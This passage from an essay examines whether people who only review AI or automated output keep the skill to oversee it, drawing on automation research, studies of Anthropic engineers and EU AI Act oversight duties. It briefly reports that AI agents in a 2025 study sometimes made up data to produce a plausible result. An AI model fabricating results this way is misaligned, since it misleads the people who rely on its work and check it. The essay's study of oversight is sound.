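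Bainbridge also saw a problem that practice alone can't solve. A company may install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operators, and then ask the operators to check those decisions. They can only assess whether a decision looks acceptable, and it is unclear what they should base this on if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She argued that if operators must check the details, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even when other methods would be more efficient. Critics that check a plan against known faults meet this requirement better than critics that calculate their own plan, because a doctor can look at the rule about asthma and see whether it applies to the patient.

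### Whether making things teaches people to judge them

The most direct test of this comes from research on piloting. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens had some students use a control stick to keep a cursor on a moving target, while others watched an autopilot do it. Occasionally, the cursor suddenly became harder to control, and the students had to pull a trigger when they noticed.

The experiment lasted six days. One group steered for three days and then monitored the autopilot for three. A second group monitored first and then steered, and a third monitored throughout.

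Students who had steered first were significantly better at monitoring than students who were new to it (p < 0.05), but students who had already spent three days monitoring were not. Steering was apparently better preparation for monitoring than monitoring itself. Monitoring first gave students at most a small head start at steering, which disappeared after a day.

Kessel and Wickens's explanation is that steering builds a mental model of how the system responds, which people can still use when they are only watching. The journal version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), adds that monitors who had steered before relied on different cues.

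The argument for proposing depends on this kind of transfer. But only 18 students took part, and following a dot is very different from planning a treatment. Someone steering feels how the system responds within a second or two, whereas a doctor who writes a plan may wait weeks to learn whether it worked, and may never learn whether another plan would have worked better.

Other studies of people who monitor machines don't all agree. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the US research organisation MITRE, calls the work comparing manual and automatic control "both sparse and contradictory". In one study, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft in zero visibility with some of the controls on automatic. They took longer to notice faults in the controls they were handling themselves than in the automatic ones, and the only faults they missed entirely were in the manual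 controls. One explanation in the review, from William Rouse, is that steering gives people useful cues but takes up attention, so it helps only if they have attention to spare.

The pilots' results concern what people notice while they are steering, so they don't contradict the finding that people who have steered in the past monitor better. The results are a reason to separate steering from monitoring, which a machine critic can do by waiting until the doctor has finished the plan before commenting.

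Gawron also describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier that is closer to diagnosis. Thirty maritime students dealt with faults in a simulated control task, each with help from one of two support systems. One system required students to enter values from the malfunctioning parts, while the other diagnosed the problem automatically. Both systems gave the same advice, but students with the automatic one took more wrong actions. After the researchers removed the systems, the students who had entered values took a more structured approach to the problems.

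Even a small part in the work seems to have made these students better at using the advice and better prepared to work without it. But entering values requires much less of them than proposing a diagnosis, and a structured approach can still lead to a wrong answer.

Skill at proposing solutions may also not be enough for oversight. In *Debugging* (2008), Fitzgerald and colleagues gave 21 computing students at seven colleges and universities a programming task and a debugging task. Most of the good debuggers were good programmers, but some of the good programmers could not debug successfully. *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students’ Debugging Behaviour in Python* (2025) cites another study with the same pattern. Results from a few novices can't show that programming skill causes debugging skill, but they suggest that it is usually necessary for debugging well, but not sufficient.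 An overseer who has only proposed solutions may therefore need separate practice at finding faults in other people's.

### Whether judging is practice too

Overseers would not need to propose anything if reviewing alone kept up their skill. Research on students gives this idea some support. Lundstrom and Baker (2009), in *To give is better than to receive*, studied 91 students in nine second-language writing classes. Those who gave feedback on other students' work improved their own writing more than those who received feedback.

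Graner ran a smaller classroom experiment, which The Learning Scientists describe in *Who Benefits More From Peer Feedback*. Students in one English class edited each other's drafts. Students in another used a checklist to critique two sample essays and then their own drafts, and received no feedback. Both classes improved, with no significant difference between them, but two classes are too few to show that the methods work equally well.

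Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2022), in *Productive versus vicarious failure*, compared students who tried to solve problems before a lesson with students who saw another student's attempts. Both activities prepared students equally well for the lesson, although some earlier experiments had favoured students' own attempts. Experts may also learn from reviewing. *Does peer reviewing benefit reviewers?* uses data from 60 physical science journals and concludes that researchers learn from the papers they review. Its evidence is that reviewers later cite those papers, which shows that they know about the work but not that they have become better scientists.

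The students who critiqued other people's essays evidently benefited from it, and this seems to conflict with the view that people learn only from their own attempts. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) come close to that view in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. They argue that nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings, and that a learner whose tool does the attempting and revising neither uses the ability nor develops it.

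But the students also had their own essays to write, while engineers who only review have no draft on which to try out what they learn from reviewing. Student essays also contain many faults, whereas someone who reviews a good machine's work finds few.

People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens there. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. In an experiment that Gawron summarises, people detected 70 percent of an engine's malfunctions when they monitored it themselves, but less than 40 percent when an automatic system monitored it and they only had to watch over the system. In another experiment by the same researchers, people caught fewer of an automatic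 system's failures the more reliable it was.

*Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* describes the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who move from operating a system to supervising it often become worse at detecting its errors and taking over. Reviewing a machine's plans could therefore be a poor way to practice, even if people learn from reviewing a classmate's essay.

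### Knowing when the critic is wrong

The critic may object to a sound plan or pass a bad one, so people who propose solutions still have to oversee it. Proposing should help with false objections, since a doctor who chose a drug for a reason can weigh that reason against the criticism. AIDA's designers thought this was why its users coped fairly well with a case that the program only partly covered.

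Proposing a plan doesn't help a doctor catch a mistake that the machine critic misses. The doctor already believes the plan is right, and the lack of comment seems to confirm it. Tao and colleagues also found that writing a draft didn't guarantee that their students would judge the comments well.

But committing to an answer first also shows people where to look for the machine's mistakes. Suppose a doctor handles 200 cases a year and gets 20 wrong, the machine gets 10 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the machine goes first, its 10 bad plans are mixed in with 190 good ones, and nothing distinguishes them. If the doctor decides first and then sees the machine's plan, they disagree in about 28 cases, which include nine of the machine's 10 mistakes. In the remaining case, both are wrong.

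The table shows what happens if the doctor's skill declines or the machine improves. It leaves out cases where both are wrong.

| In 200 cases | Skilled doctor | Doctor out of practice | Skilled doctor, better machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's mistakes | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Machine's mistakes | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Disagreements | 28 | 64 | about 22 |
| Disagreements in which the machine is wrong | 9 | 7 | about 2 |
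| Share in which the machine is wrong | 32% | 11% | about 8% |

The skilled doctor still has to work out who is right in those 28 cases. Always deferring to the machine would leave 10 mistakes a year, half as many as the doctor makes alone. To do better, the doctor has to overrule the machine more times in the nine cases where it is wrong than in the 19 where it is right.

When a doctor is out of practice, the machine's mistakes are harder to pick out because more of the disagreements come from the doctor's own mistakes. This is the best reason to think that overseers need to keep their skill. But a better machine has much the same effect as a worse doctor, so by this arithmetic proposing becomes less useful for oversight as the machine's lead over the doctor grows. In practice, doctors and machines also find some of the same cases hard, so fewer of the machine's mistakes would show up as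 disagreements.

### Pressure to let the machine go first

When a person proposes and then responds to a machine's comments, the work can take longer than if either did it alone. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had the extra work of checking the computer.

Letting the machine go first can save a lot of time and money. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 skilled workers with four AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves. The 16 tasks covered areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents did worse work and sometimes made up data to produce a plausible result. But they were 90 to 96 percent cheaper and 88 to 97 percent faster, so a job that took a person an hour would have taken an agent between two and seven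 minutes.

The workers could also use AI tools. When they fitted AI into their usual way of working, it made them 24.3 percent more efficient. When they had it do the work for them, they were 17.7 percent slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. They chose how to use AI, so some of this difference may come from differences in the people or the tasks.

If these figures are right, letting the machine go first was not worthwhile in 2025 when people checked its work properly. This gives employers only a weak reason to keep having people go first, because models have improved a great deal since then and an employer can always save time by checking less.

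In 2025, one Anthropic engineer estimated that at least 70 percent of their work had already shifted from writing new code to reviewing and revising it. More than half of the staff surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and people consistently kept high-level design for themselves. Yet between February and August 2025, design and planning rose from 1 to 10 percent of tasks in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Over the same period, the average longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May.

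Anthropic sells Claude and its staff are unusually keen users, so the share of code written by AI may be much lower at other companies. That share also doesn't measure who makes the decisions. An engineer who settles the design and has Claude write the code is still proposing something, and a critic could review the design before any code exists. People may well continue to propose first in this way, setting the overall plan and leaving the details to the machine. They would then keep practising design but not the close reading of code needed to find mistakes in the details.

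### Skills that people may not need

Some people doubt that the loss matters. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) asks whether it is a problem for basic skills to fade if people get more done with better results. An Anthropic engineer said their skills were definitely declining but could come back if needed. Another thought that worrying about getting rusty assumes programming will return to how it was, which they did not expect. Van de Sande and colleagues made a related point with their idea of "skill reallocation" in colonoscopy.

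The argument that machines will always be available is a good one when the machine is dependable and there is another way to catch its faults. Most programmers no longer manage a computer's memory by hand, and the tools that do it are predictable enough that few people need the old skill. A language model's mistakes are much harder to predict. One Anthropic employee was less worried about being able to do the work alone than about being able to use AI safely, and always having AI available would not resolve that worry.

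Skills will plausibly come back for someone who once had them and has time to practise. That doesn't help a junior engineer who never learned to debug, or a pilot who has to take over within seconds. An accounting department could probably take a month to relearn how to calculate depreciation, as long as somebody noticed that the software had gone wrong.

### Keeping overseers in practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if manual control was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to cover general strategies and not just set responses. She also noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

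Aviation has adopted a version of this. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, which encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. That is sensible, but flying by hand may not exercise the skills that fade most, since the pilots in Casner's simulator study had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires than with handling the aircraft.

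Some medical specialties have minimum caseloads. Radiologists in the United States must interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years to remain qualified to read them. This quota protects unaided skill only if radiologists do some of the reading without software. Hospitals could add days with the software off, but the Polish colonoscopy study suggests this may not be enough. Doctors there regularly worked without the software and detection still fell, though the software may not have caused the fall.

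There is better evidence about trainees. In both the Turkish school trial and Anthropic's coding trial, people who practised without AI did better on the test afterwards than those who could get answers from it. This is a fair reason for trainees to do some of their practice without AI that gives answers. However, these results concern never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place, and neither study followed people long enough to show whether the advantage lasts.

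No trial seems to have shown that any particular amount of unaided practice keeps experienced workers able to catch a machine's mistakes. Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do a task themselves even when they know Claude could do it. They say this keeps them sharp, but nobody has measured whether it does or how often they would need to do it.

An organisation that can't have people propose every time could ask them to do so in a random tenth of cases. A doctor with 200 cases a year would then write 20 plans, which may be too few to maintain the skill. But 50 such doctors at a hospital would together write 1,000. If about 60 percent of those plans were right, the standard error of the doctors' success rate would be around 1.5 percentage points, which would give the hospital a reasonable chance of noticing a 5-point fall from one year to the next.

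To test oversight itself, the hospital would also need to give doctors some machine plans with known faults and count how many they caught. It should do this in a separate exercise that the doctors know about. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often during real work, because operators would stop trusting it.

European law is due to require competent overseers, though later than planned. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, and override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed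 them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Neither article requires overseers to practise or be tested without the system. A hospital might try to meet the training requirement with a course on how the software works, but if Bainbridge is right, doctors who take the course and then only approve the software's plans will not remember much of it.
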